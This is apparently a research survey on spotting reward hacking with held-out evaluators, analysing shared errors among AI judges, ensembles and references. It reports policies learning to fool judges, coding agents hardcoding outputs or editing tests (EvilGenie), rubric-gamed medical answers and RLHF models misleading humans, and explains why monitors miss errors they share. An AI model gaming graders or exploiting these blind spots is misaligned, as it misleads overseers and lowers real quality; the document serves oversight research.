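If the developer instead trains on the average of the two evaluators, the error in the reward has a variance of only one half. An output with a reward of 3 then has an expected quality of 2, so the ensemble selects better outputs. But each member gives these outputs an average score of 3, so their average scores don't differ, although both overrate the outputs by 1 point on average. Only a third evaluator outside the reward, with an average score of 2, would reveal the error.

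Members of an ensemble can still disagree about individual outputs, and a rise in that disagreement may be a useful warning. When Coste and colleagues trained a policy on the ensemble's mean reward with reinforcement learning, the variance between members nearly tripled with clean labels and grew about 2.5-fold with noisy ones. When they penalized the variance, it grew by only about 20% with noisy labels, because the policy learned to avoid outputs on which the members disagreed. The penalty removes some exploits, but it also makes low disagreement weaker evidence that an output is good, since training has selected for it. Afrin and Shihab prove that no comparison among the members can expose an error that all of them share.

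A developer with five evaluators therefore has to decide whether to hold one out of the reward. Using all five may produce a better policy but leaves no evaluator to check it with. Holding one out makes the reward somewhat less robust. The loss is largest when the held-out evaluator is the one least like the others, but that evaluator is also the most likely to reveal errors that the other four share.

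## Why the gap misses errors that the evaluators share

A held-out evaluator can expose only errors that it doesn't make itself. Suppose an answer has a true quality of 0.5, and the proxy and the held-out evaluator are both AI judges that score it 0.4 too high because it has headings. If the proxy adds another error of 0.1, it scores the answer 1.0 and the held-out evaluator scores it 0.9. The gap is 0.1, although the proxy overstates the answer's quality by 0.5.

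In general, let $Q$ be the true quality of an output, $C$ the error that both evaluators make, and $U$ and $V$ the errors that each makes alone:

$$\text{proxy's score} = Q + C + U, \qquad \text{held-out score} = Q + C + V$$

Subtracting the held-out evaluator's score from the proxy's score leaves a gap of $U - V$. The gap is useful because the true quality cancels, but the shared error $C$ cancels too. The proxy's *overstatement*, its score minus the true quality, is $C + U$.

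### How much of the overstatement stays visible

Extending the earlier noise model to two evaluators shows how much the gap misses. This calculation is an original derivation from a simple model, not a published result. Let $Z = C + U$ be the proxy's total error and $W = C + V$ the held-out evaluator's. Quality, $Z$ and $W$ are jointly normal with means of zero. The two errors are independent of quality and have equal variance and correlation $\rho$.

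As before, the expected overstatement at a proxy score of $s$, written $\mathbb{E}[Z \mid s]$, is $s$ times the error's share of the score's variance. For the held-out evaluator's expected error on the same outputs, the covariance of the two errors, $\rho\,\text{Var}(Z)$, takes the place of the proxy's error variance, so the result is $\rho$ times the overstatement. The expected gap is the difference between the two errors:

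$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gap} \mid s] = (1 - \rho) \cdot \mathbb{E}[Z \mid s]$$

With the earlier numbers, both variances at 1 and a proxy score of 3, the overstatement is 1.5.

| Correlation of the errors | Held-out score | Visible gap | True overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.85 | 0.15 | 1.5 |

The outputs are equally bad in all three rows. A developer who knew $\rho$ could divide the gap by $1 - \rho$ to recover the overstatement, but when the correlation is high, a small error in $\rho$ can change the estimate a lot. A gap of 0.15 implies an overstatement of 1.5 if $\rho$ is 0.9, and of 3 if $\rho$ is 0.95.

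The same share applies to a small step of training. By the covariance formula, a step of size $\eta$ raises the average overstatement by about $\eta\,\text{Var}(Z)$ and the average gap by $(1-\rho)$ times as much. With a correlation of 0.6, the two training curves therefore separate at 40% of the rate at which the proxy's score diverges from true quality.

If the two errors have different variances, the visible share becomes $1 - \rho\,\sigma_W/\sigma_Z$, where $\sigma_W$ and $\sigma_Z$ are the standard deviations of the held-out evaluator's and the proxy's errors. At a correlation of 0.6, a held-out evaluator with errors half as large as the proxy's reveals 70% of the overstatement. If its errors are twice as large, the share is −20%, so the evaluator overrates the selected outputs even more than the proxy does and the gap has the wrong sign. A more accurate held-out evaluator therefore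 helps even when it doesn't lower the correlation.

### An ensemble hides more of its remaining error

When the proxy is the average of $k$ judges, their individual errors partly cancel, and what remains for the policy to exploit is mostly shared. If every pair of judges has an error correlation of $\rho$, including pairs with the held-out judge, the visible share of the overstatement falls to

$$\frac{1-\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

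The next table uses the same variances as before, a correlation of 0.6 and a reward of 3.

| Judges in the reward | True overstatement | Visible gap | Visible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.60 | 40% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 25% |
| 5 | 1.21 | 0.14 | 12% |
| 20 | 1.15 | 0.04 | 3% |

Replacing the single judge with an ensemble of five reduces the overstatement by about a fifth but the gap by about three quarters. An alarm that goes off at a gap of 0.3 would catch the single judge's overstatement but miss the ensemble's, which is nearly as large. A small gap is therefore weaker evidence of quality when the reward comes from an ensemble.

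A held-out judge of a different kind misses much less of the five-judge ensemble's overstatement. If its errors have a correlation of only 0.2 with those of each ensemble member, it reveals 71% of the overstatement.

### Disagreement measures the other part of the error

Developers might hope to use disagreement inside an ensemble as a substitute for a held-out evaluator. Afrin and Shihab show why it tracks the wrong quantity. They measure disagreement on an output as the average squared distance of the judges' scores from their mean. If each of $J$ judges makes the shared error $C$ plus an independent error $U$ of its own, then

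$$\text{variance of the mean's error} = \text{Var}(C) + \frac{\text{Var}(U)}{J}$$

$$\text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\text{Var}(U)$$

Error that all the judges share adds to the error of their mean score but not to their disagreement. For example, two panels might each have four judges whose individual errors have a variance of 1. In the first panel the errors are independent, so the expected disagreement is 0.75 and the variance of the mean's error is 0.25. In the second, the judges share 0.6 of that variance, so the expected disagreement drops to 0.3 and the variance of the mean's error rises to 0.7. The second panel is therefore less reliable, even though its judges agree more.

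Disagreement also includes any offset that one judge applies equally to every response to a prompt. If that judge is the proxy, the offset adds to the gap too. It doesn't change which response wins under a plain average of the judges' scores, and comparing scores between responses to the same prompt removes it.

### The effective number of judges

The variance of the mean's error also tells how many independent judges a correlated panel is worth. With equal error variances and an average correlation of $\rho$, the effective number is

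$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

Three judges with a correlation of 0.6 count as about 1.4 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation never raises that number above $1/\rho$, or 1.67. The formula comes from survey sampling, where people in the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers and so provide less information than the same number of people sampled independently.

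Afrin and Shihab connect this number to best-of-n. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the expected overstatement of the selected output is at most

$$\sqrt{2v \log n}$$

where $v$ is the variance of the mean's error, apart from any constant offset for the prompt. Five independent judges lower this limit by 55% compared with a single judge. Five judges with a correlation of 0.6 lower it by only 18%.

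A higher effective number doesn't guarantee more reliable decisions. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) calculate that ten judges built from five small open models have an effective number of about 3.5. They warn that this number describes the variance of the average error rate, and that it doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote or mean that 3.5 judges could replace the ten.

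In one experiment, up to 20% of the labels in a set of 2,000 comparisons were altered to create cases where judges with a strong bias towards the first or second position formed a wrong majority. As these cases became more common, the average correlation between judges fell from 0.22 to about 0.07, and the effective number of independent judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0. Yet the decisions with the strongest majorities became less accurate, with 90% correct when 5% of labels were altered and 79% correct when 20% were. When one group of judges errs and another doesn't, the split lowers the average correlation. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens naturally.

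### What the scores alone cannot settle

All these formulas require the correlation of the errors, and a developer who has only scores can't calculate the errors. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores can determine that correlation. Let $h$ be any quantity that varies between responses and averages zero. Adding $h$ to the true quality of each response and subtracting it from every judge's error changes the shared error but leaves all the scores, and therefore every statistic computed from them, the same.

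In the earlier example of an exploit that fooled three reward models, the models gave scores of 2.4, 2.5 and 2.6. The answer's true quality could be 2.5, with errors of −0.1, 0 and 0.1, or it could be 0.5, with errors of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1. The scores alone can't distinguish these two cases. Eisenstein and colleagues found real exploits that every member of an ensemble rewarded, so the second case can happen in practice.

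The proof also applies to a panel that includes the held-out judge, so keeping that judge out of the reward doesn't remove the limit. The held-out score is informative only to the extent that developers have reason to believe the held-out judge's errors differ from the proxy's. That reason has to come from an outside measure of quality or from assumptions about how the errors arise.

*CARE* (2026), a method for combining judges' scores, takes the second route. It models each score as depending on a hidden quality factor and on hidden confounders that influence several judges at once, and estimates these from the pattern of scores. It must then identify which hidden factor is quality, and a wrong choice would treat a shared bias as quality. CARE was among the rules that did no better than a plain average in Afrin and Shihab's test on mathematics problems.

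### One outside reference, or two

The other method is to score some outputs with a reference, such as an answer key or a person, and treat the difference between a judge's score and the reference score as the judge's error. If the reference score for an output is too low, every judge appears to have overrated that output, so noise in the reference looks the same as an error that all the judges share.

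The distortion can be large. Suppose two judges have independent errors with a variance of 1, and the reference has independent noise with the same variance. Each judge's apparent error then has a variance of 2. The covariance between the apparent errors is 1, all of it from the reference, so the judges' errors appear to have a correlation of 0.5.

Afrin and Shihab remove this distortion with a second reference. They calculate one judge's errors against reference A and the other's against reference B. With $S$ and $H$ for the scores of the proxy and the held-out judge,

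$$\text{Cov}(S - A,\; H - B) = \text{Cov}(Z, W)$$

The first difference contains the proxy's error and A's noise, and the second contains the held-out judge's error and B's noise. If the two noises are independent of each other and of the judges' errors, the covariance of the two differences equals the covariance of the judges' errors. Using the same judge in both differences gives that judge's error variance, so the two references are enough to calculate $\rho$.

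In a simulation with 200,000 draws, the true variance of a four-judge panel's average error was 0.625. When the reference noise had a variance of 1, the estimate from one reference was 1.626 and the estimate from two references was 0.623. The simulated noises were independent by construction, so the result confirms the algebra but doesn't show that real references have independent noise.

### What the audits found

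Afrin and Shihab measured the effective number for four reward models from three model families, using responses from two small language models. It was 1.56 for the first language model's responses and 1.49 for the second's. Using four reward models instead of one to pick the best of 32 responses reduced the overstatement of the chosen response's quality from 1.19 to 0.80 for the first language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the second. The quality lost by not choosing the best response fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45.

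The reference in this audit was a single reward model from a fourth family, so the figure of about 1.5 has the weakness described above. Four judges with independent errors would look like only 1.6 independent judges if the reference were as noisy as each of them. A reference that shared the judges' errors would make them look more independent than they are. The audit also tested only one four-model panel, so it can't separate the benefit of adding judges from the effect of which judges were chosen.

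A second audit compared two possible references, reward models built on Llama and Mistral. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. If each model's score were true quality plus independent noise, the correlation could be negative only by chance in a small sample, because the shared quality would push both scores in the same direction. At least one of the models was therefore probably a poor measure of quality on open-ended prompts, where developers most need a substitute for an answer key.

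Afrin and Shihab also derive a guarantee on how far search can exploit a panel. It starts from a two-reference estimate of the error variance and adds a margin for sampling error. They tested it on GSM8K, with the answer key as one reference and a reward model as the other. The estimated variance was typically 0.017, but with 80 pairs of responses the margin was about 0.61. In all 855 combinations of panel, rule and search size, the guarantee was valid but uninformative, because it only limited the loss of quality to at most 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shrinking the margin to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

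### References that share the judges' error

The two-reference method fails if the references share some of the judges' errors. This would happen if a language model that favors headings, as the judges do, wrote the references. If each reference contains half of the judges' shared error, subtracting a reference removes half of that error from each judge's score, and the covariance of the two differences captures only a quarter of the shared variance.

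Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, shows that under stronger assumptions even contaminated references can reveal the shared error. The model allows one shared error, which affects all judges equally and each reference to its own unknown degree. Let $K$ be the covariance between two judges, $M_1$ and $M_2$ the covariances between the judges' average and each reference, and $P$ the covariance between the references. The variance of true quality is then

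$$\text{Var}(Q) = \frac{K P - M_1 M_2}{K + P - M_1 - M_2}$$

For the references that contain half of the shared error, with a quality variance of 1 and a shared error variance of 0.6, the covariances are $K = 1.6$, $M_1 = M_2 = 1.3$ and $P = 1.15$. The formula gives $0.15/0.15 = 1$, which is the quality variance. Subtracting this from $K$ gives the shared error variance of 0.6.

Trusting one reference without checking it can hide errors in another. In Sunkavalli's simulations, the second reference's errors had a true correlation of 0.5 with the shared error. A conventional method that assumed the first reference was clean estimated this correctly when the assumption held. When the first reference's errors had a correlation of 0.6 with the shared error, the method estimated −0.002 for the second, which made it look clean.

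The formula has not yet worked on a real panel. It requires all judges to respond equally strongly to quality, and both real panels failed Sunkavalli's preliminary test of this. One panel was three people rating stories, and the other was six language models grading mathematics and science answers. The language models' responsiveness to quality ranged from 0.32 to 0.87, instead of the required 1. When Sunkavalli ran the formula on them anyway, using constructed references with correlations of 0, 0.4 and 0.7, it returned 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03, although a correlation cannot exceed 1.

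Two limits would remain even with a suitable panel. An error that affects every judge and every reference equally is indistinguishable from quality, so the formula counts it as quality. If all the evaluators rate on a coarse scale, such as 1 to 5, the data don't determine how contaminated a reference is, however many references there are.

### The correlation can change during training

A correlation measured before training describes the starting policy's outputs, which training changes. Two evaluators with different errors on ordinary answers may have the same error on a kind of answer that the starting policy never produced. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, both point out that the same limit applies to a proxy's accuracy.

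Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this directly. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered GSM8K problems, judged its own answers without an answer key, and learned to prefer the ones it accepted. Zhou suppressed the model's step-by-step reasoning to keep accuracy low and leave room for hacking. Over training, the share of its answers that the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Judges that had no part in the training then graded the same answers.

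| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after | Share of the proxy's rise visible in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the proxy) | 65.1% | 90.6% | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 65% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 3% |

The last column is calculated from the others. Accepting a wrong answer is always an error, so the gap on these answers widened by the rise in the proxy's acceptance rate minus the rise in the other judge's. If Qwen3-8B had been the held-out evaluator, the gap would have barely moved even though the proxy's error rate rose by 25 points. These figures come from one training run, though Zhou found the same loss of discrimination in two others.

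After training, the judges shared some errors in cases where none of them had erred before. Judges from all three model families accepted 255 wrong answers that they had not all accepted before training. In 117 of these cases, no judge had accepted the policy's answer before training, so a test of the judges' independence on the starting policy's outputs would have counted every judge as right.

Measuring the correlation again after training could also mislead. Before training, judges from the three families unanimously accepted 43.8% of the wrong answers, 1.8 times the rate expected from independent judges with the same error rates. After training, they unanimously accepted 55.2%, but this was only 1.2 times the expected rate. The judges therefore appeared more independent, even though they were all wrong together more often. Correlation measures how the judges' errors vary together across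 outputs. Once nearly every output exploits the same weakness, the shared error is almost constant and adds almost nothing to the correlation.

Zhou also trained the policy against a strict ensemble of the three families, which accepted an answer only if all of them did. The share of wrong answers accepted rose from 41% to 73% for the ensemble and from 56% to 85% for a held-out Qwen3-14B judge. The gap on wrong answers therefore rose by only about 3 points while the ensemble's error rate rose by 32. The gap captured roughly 10% of the increase, which is in line with the prediction that ensembles hide more of their remaining error, but the test used only 128 problems and a different combination rule. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, describes a related case in which policies trained with reasoning judges produced outputs that also fooled the gold judge.

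Changing how a judge works reduced the shared error far more than changing its model family. When Zhou told the Qwen3-4B judge to recompute the solution and reject doubtful answers, it still accepted 72% of the trained policy's wrong answers. When the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, it accepted 1.2%. The second method requires a judge that can solve the problem and a task with a single checkable answer, so it offers little help with essays or medical advice.

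Training doesn't always change a judge's errors. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated an AI judge on answers from four models and then used it to train a fifth. The judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps. However, the run was short, and in 57% of the groups of eight, the answers were all correct or all incorrect. The policy could learn almost nothing from those groups, so it had few chances to find an exploit.

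The correlation therefore needs to be re-estimated on the current policy's outputs. Hossain and colleagues found that 25 to 100 trusted labels were enough for their experiments, but even 100 would correct a gap only roughly. With 100 exact labels and a true correlation of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.46 to 0.71, so a gap of 0.6 could mean an overstatement of anything from 1.1 to 2.1. It would be better to use the same 100 labels to measure the overstatement directly. In the noise model, averaging the proxy's error over 100 labelled outputs with a score of 3 gives an overstatement of 1.5, plus or minus 0.14.

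## How independent the available evaluators are

Developers can use another AI model, a judge with different instructions, a set of hidden tests or people as the held-out evaluator. Most measurements of how much these evaluators' errors differ use ordinary answers produced before any training against a judge. They therefore don't cover the shared errors that can appear during a training run, as in Zhou's experiment.

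### Nine judges from seven developers

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of how independent AI judges are. Nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and a judge counted as wrong if it disagreed with the most common human label.

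The nine judges' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.39, ranging from 0.16 to 0.60. The panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, by the formula for the effective number of judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all be wrong on less than one item on average. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

A majority vote of the panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Simulated judges with the same individual error patterns but independent votes reached about 94%. Kohli repeated the test on RewardBench, a set of paired responses in which one is known to be better. Judging such pairs is closer to what a proxy does in training. The average correlation was 0.44, and the best single judge was right on 95.5% of the pairs, compared with 92.7% for the majority vote.

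In the earlier noise model, a held-out judge whose errors have a 0.44 correlation with the proxy's would reveal 56% of the proxy's overstatement. This estimate is rough because the correlation comes from right-or-wrong verdicts rather than scores.

Some of the correlation may come from items on which people split almost evenly, because several judges may reasonably pick the less common label and all be counted as wrong. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was somewhat higher at 2.7, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.30. But when Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with a similar level of human disagreement, the average correlation dropped to 0.06, so broad differences in difficulty explain little of the 0.39.

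Errors in the answer key can also look like errors that the models share. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the answers of 37 models to more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same answer and the key marked it wrong. In six of those cases, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. The models were therefore mostly right where they agreed most, but this doesn't extend to the other 153 questions that all or nearly all of them missed, where their choices were often more scattered.

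### Whether a different developer helps

Choosing a held-out judge from a different developer slightly lowers the error correlation. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 15 models from nine developers on a mix of mathematics and general knowledge questions, and on a harder exam. The table gives the average error correlations.

| Test | Same developer | Different developers |
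|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder exam | 0.40 | 0.38 |

The difference was larger on RewardBench (0.11), but Kohli's panel contained only two pairs of judges from the same developer. In the noise model, lowering the correlation by 0.05 reveals only another 5% of the overstatement.

Whether two models share a developer is also a poor predictor of how correlated a particular pair will be. The three highest correlations in Kohli's panel were all between models from different developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.44 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. If these figures carried over to scoring a policy's outputs, a team that used Claude as the proxy and Gemini as the held-out judge would see 40% of the overstatement, while a team that used the two OpenAI models would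 see 56%.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme pair. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. The researchers knew of no published connection between the two models, but an undisclosed common origin would explain the match. The study covered 71 models answering about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 349 models answering about 12,000 from another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second, compared with 33% and 13% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options.

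Two models can agree on wrong answers more often than chance without having a common origin, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. To separate the possible causes, Kim and colleagues used a regression that also accounted for the models' accuracy. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement on errors by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6. On the smaller one, sharing a developer raised it by only 2.2 points.

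Asking a different model is still better than asking the same model again. Chen compared votes among three different models of similar accuracy with votes among three answers from the single best model. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 across the different models and 0.80 across repeated answers from the same model. Voting among different models was more accurate by 2.7 percentage points on average. On mathematics problems where the different models' errors were more alike, the advantage fell to 2.0 points and was not statistically significant.

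### Whether a more capable judge helps

More accurate models tend to make more similar errors. In Kim and colleagues' regression for the smaller leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on errors 13.5 points more often than two models of average accuracy, about six times the effect of sharing a developer. On the larger leaderboard, the increase was 5.0 points, a little less than the effect of sharing a developer.

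Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two accurate models agree often just because both are right, so the measure counts only agreement beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models choose the same option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the same probability for independent models with their accuracies and with errors spread evenly over the wrong options. For example, two independent models that are each right half the time on ten-option questions agree on about 28% of them. If two real models with that accuracy agree on 60%, then $\kappa$ is about 0.45.

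The researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. Similarity rose with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The data came from multiple-choice tests and from models released by early 2025, so they don't show whether the trend has continued in current models.

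A more capable held-out judge therefore makes fewer errors, but those it does make are more likely to coincide with the proxy's. In the earlier formula, the visible share of the overstatement is $1 - \rho\,\sigma_W/\sigma_Z$. Suppose a better judge raises the correlation from 0.4 to 0.6. If its errors are half as large as the proxy's, the visible share rises from 60% to 70%. If they are only a fifth smaller, the share falls to 52%. A more capable judge is thus a better choice only if its errors shrink enough to offset the higher correlation.

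A held-out judge may also score a policy too highly if the two models are similar. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after an adjustment for the models' accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

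Kim and colleagues explain that a judge relying on its own answer accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake, and rejects a right answer to any question it gets wrong. When they graded other models against one model's answers, the grades were generally too high for models less accurate than that model, especially those from its own family. A held-out judge from the policy's family may therefore overrate the policy and shrink the gap between the proxy and held-out scores, even if the proxy comes from another family.

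### Questions that every model gets wrong

Correlations between pairs of judges don't determine how often a whole panel fails together. Suppose that three judges are each wrong on half of all outputs and that no two of them have correlated errors. On each output, either exactly one judge or all three might be wrong. If those four possible patterns are equally likely, all three judges are wrong on a quarter of the outputs. But the same error rates and correlations could also arise if the judges never all failed together, with either exactly two or none of them wrong on each output and those four patterns equally likely.

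Chen proves that this ambiguity exists for any panel of three or more and measures joint failures in 67 models from 21 developers. All 67 models gave wrong answers to the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 95% confidence interval for the observed rate is 3.0% to 8.1%, so the excess is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

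A simple model shows how joint failures can persist as a panel grows. Suppose that every judge fails on a fraction $\pi$ of questions, and that on the rest each judge errs independently with probability $a$. The chance that all $m$ judges are wrong on a question is then

$$\beta(m) = \pi + (1-\pi)\,a^m$$

With $\pi$ at 5% and $a$ at 20%, the pairwise correlation is only 0.17, yet all three judges on a three-judge panel are wrong on 5.8% of questions, and all ten on a ten-judge panel are wrong on 5.0%. If those ten judges erred independently, they would all be wrong on fewer than one in a million questions. Adding judges makes it less likely that they are all wrong through independent errors, but the rate can't fall below 5% because every judge shares those failures.

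Question format had a large effect on how often every model failed. Chen gave models the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without answer options. At least one model got each question right when options were given, but every model was wrong on 10 questions (12.7%) without them. This is probably because a model that doesn't know the answer can still guess correctly from a list, and in a large pool at least one usually will. Correlations from multiple-choice tests may therefore understate the risk of shared errors on the open-ended answers that AI judges usually score.

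That 12.7% depends on five AI judges that graded the answers given without options to choose from. If all five rejected a correct answer, the model that wrote it would be counted as having failed. The figure also measures failures at answering questions, which is a different task from judging answers. Models that all miss a problem may give different wrong answers and reject one another's. A judge may also spot a flaw in a solution to a problem it couldn't solve. A panel might therefore approve wrong answers at a rate well below 12.7%.

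### The same judges without the rubric

A new judge model adds little independence if it follows the same instructions as the proxy. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tests this by having the panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compare answers from the starting model with answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge, both with and without the rubric. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it did not.

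The next table counts the 432 prompts, out of 500, on which a majority of the panel chose a winner both times.

| | Starting model wins without rubric | Trained policy wins without rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model wins with rubric | 51 | 8 |
| Trained policy wins with rubric | 304 | 69 |

The two verdicts matched on only 28% of these prompts. On 70%, the trained policy won with the rubric and lost without it. In this same medical run, the panel's rubric scores had stayed close to the proxy's throughout training, so anyone relying on the gap between them would have had no reason to stop the run. The panel's judges came from three developers, but they all used the proxy's rubric and therefore shared any errors caused by its omissions.

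The researchers used a language model to classify 12,956 rubric criteria. Criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or certain formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that required the judge to verify correctness, or that required something to be absent, carried 8.6%. A policy graded this way earns credit for adding relevant statements and loses little if some of them are false.

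Training changed the answers in the direction these weights favour. The policy satisfied 42.5% of the presence criteria by weight, up from 27.6%, while its success on the other criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Presence criteria account for nearly all of the gain in the rubric score. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. When the panel rated the answers on a seven-point scale, without the rubric, overall quality fell by 1.02 points. Completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

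This evidence is correlational, because the researchers didn't retrain the policy with a different rubric. They followed individual prompts through training and found that answers meeting more presence criteria tended to be longer (correlation 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). But all three quantities rose during training, so they could be correlated even if the rubric's weights weren't the cause. The share of claims that were incorrect had almost no correlation with the number of presence criteria met, which suggests that the answers contained more errors mainly because they contained more claims. Retraining with added criteria that penalize errors would test the rubric's effect more directly.

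The instructions for judging without the rubric weren't neutral either, because they favoured the starting model's short answers. They asked for separate ratings of conciseness and relevance, told the judges to count false claims, and said that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The result shows that a judge's verdict can depend heavily on its instructions, but no people compared the answers, so it doesn't show which verdict readers would share.

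The disagreement was also smaller on HealthBench prompts, where the trained policy's answers had grown less. There the panel without a rubric preferred the starting model on 57% of the prompts that produced a winner both times.

Training with a stronger judge still led to smaller drops in the overall rating given without a rubric. In medicine, that rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 after training with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. A stronger judge reduces errors in applying the rubric, but finding what the rubric leaves out requires looking beyond it.

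### Hidden tests for code

For computer programs, developers can run the code on tests the model has never had access to. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared this method with AI judges. The researchers gave three coding agents 154 difficult programming problems. Each agent worked in a folder that contained some of the tests and the script that ran them, so it could cheat by copying the expected outputs into its program or by editing the tests. The researchers held back 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten.

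The visible tests correspond to the proxy and the hidden tests to the held-out evaluator. A solution that passes every visible test but fails a hidden one has a gap between the two, and the researchers flagged it as a possible hack. The table gives the results for Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, on the 145 problems with sound tests. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

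| | Passed all tests | Passed only the visible tests | Failed visible tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate attempt | 61 | 2 | 49 |
| Reward hack | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Heuristic shortcut | 3 | 3 | 24 |

A heuristic shortcut doesn't solve the problem in general but works on many of the tests. For example, a program might search every possibility for small inputs and return 0 for all large ones. The researchers classified such shortcuts as misaligned behaviour but not as blatant reward hacking.

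The hidden tests wrongly flagged some legitimate programs that were too slow or mishandled an unusual case, and each of these programs failed only one hidden test. The hidden tests also missed three shortcuts that passed every test. They were a random part of the same collection as the visible tests, so neither part could expose a shortcut that no test in the collection exposed. Reward models trained on two halves of the same preference data have a similar weakness.

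Most of Claude Code's hacks failed even the visible tests, so they produced no gap between the visible and held-out scores. This is a serious limitation if the goal is to count every attempt to cheat. It probably matters less for monitoring reinforcement learning, where an attempt that fails the visible tests earns little reward.

AI judges did better because they read the code, where copied outputs are easy to find. On problems with sound tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known hack, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no known errors. Gabor and colleagues concluded that hidden tests added little to a good judge, but suggested using the tests as a first filter, since they take little compute.

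The evidence for this ranking is thin. The judges' results rest on about a dozen confirmed hacks, and the published rates imply only four of them were on problems with sound tests. People reviewed the solutions that a judge or another automatic check had flagged, spot-checked some of the rest, and assumed the others were legitimate. A hack that passed both the judges and the tests would therefore rarely have been counted as a miss. The agents also weren't training against the tests or the judges during the experiment, so the results don't show how reliable either would be under optimization.

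Nine other problems had defective tests, such as tests that accepted only one of several valid answers. The three agents hardcoded outputs on 22% to 44% of these problems, compared with at most 2% of the others. Hidden tests from the same collection can't correct this defect, because they may reject valid answers for the same reason.

### People as held-out evaluators

People sometimes catch errors that several AI judges share. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judges of agents that operate computers, includes a run that several judges accepted although the human label marks it as failed. In another case, an agent's description of its work made it seem successful, but a required command never appeared in the terminal. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often people do better than AI judges.

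Kohli estimated that ten human labels on the sentence pairs and two similar tasks were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine AI judges. But the most common human label served as the correct answer, so if most people misread a sentence, their mistake counted as correct. The comparison therefore probably overstates how independent the human labels are.

Errors shared by the proxy and the evaluator matter most when the proxy is a reward model trained on human preferences, because human raters who check the policy may repeat the errors that the reward model learned. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes policies that learned to persuade human evaluators that wrong answers were right.

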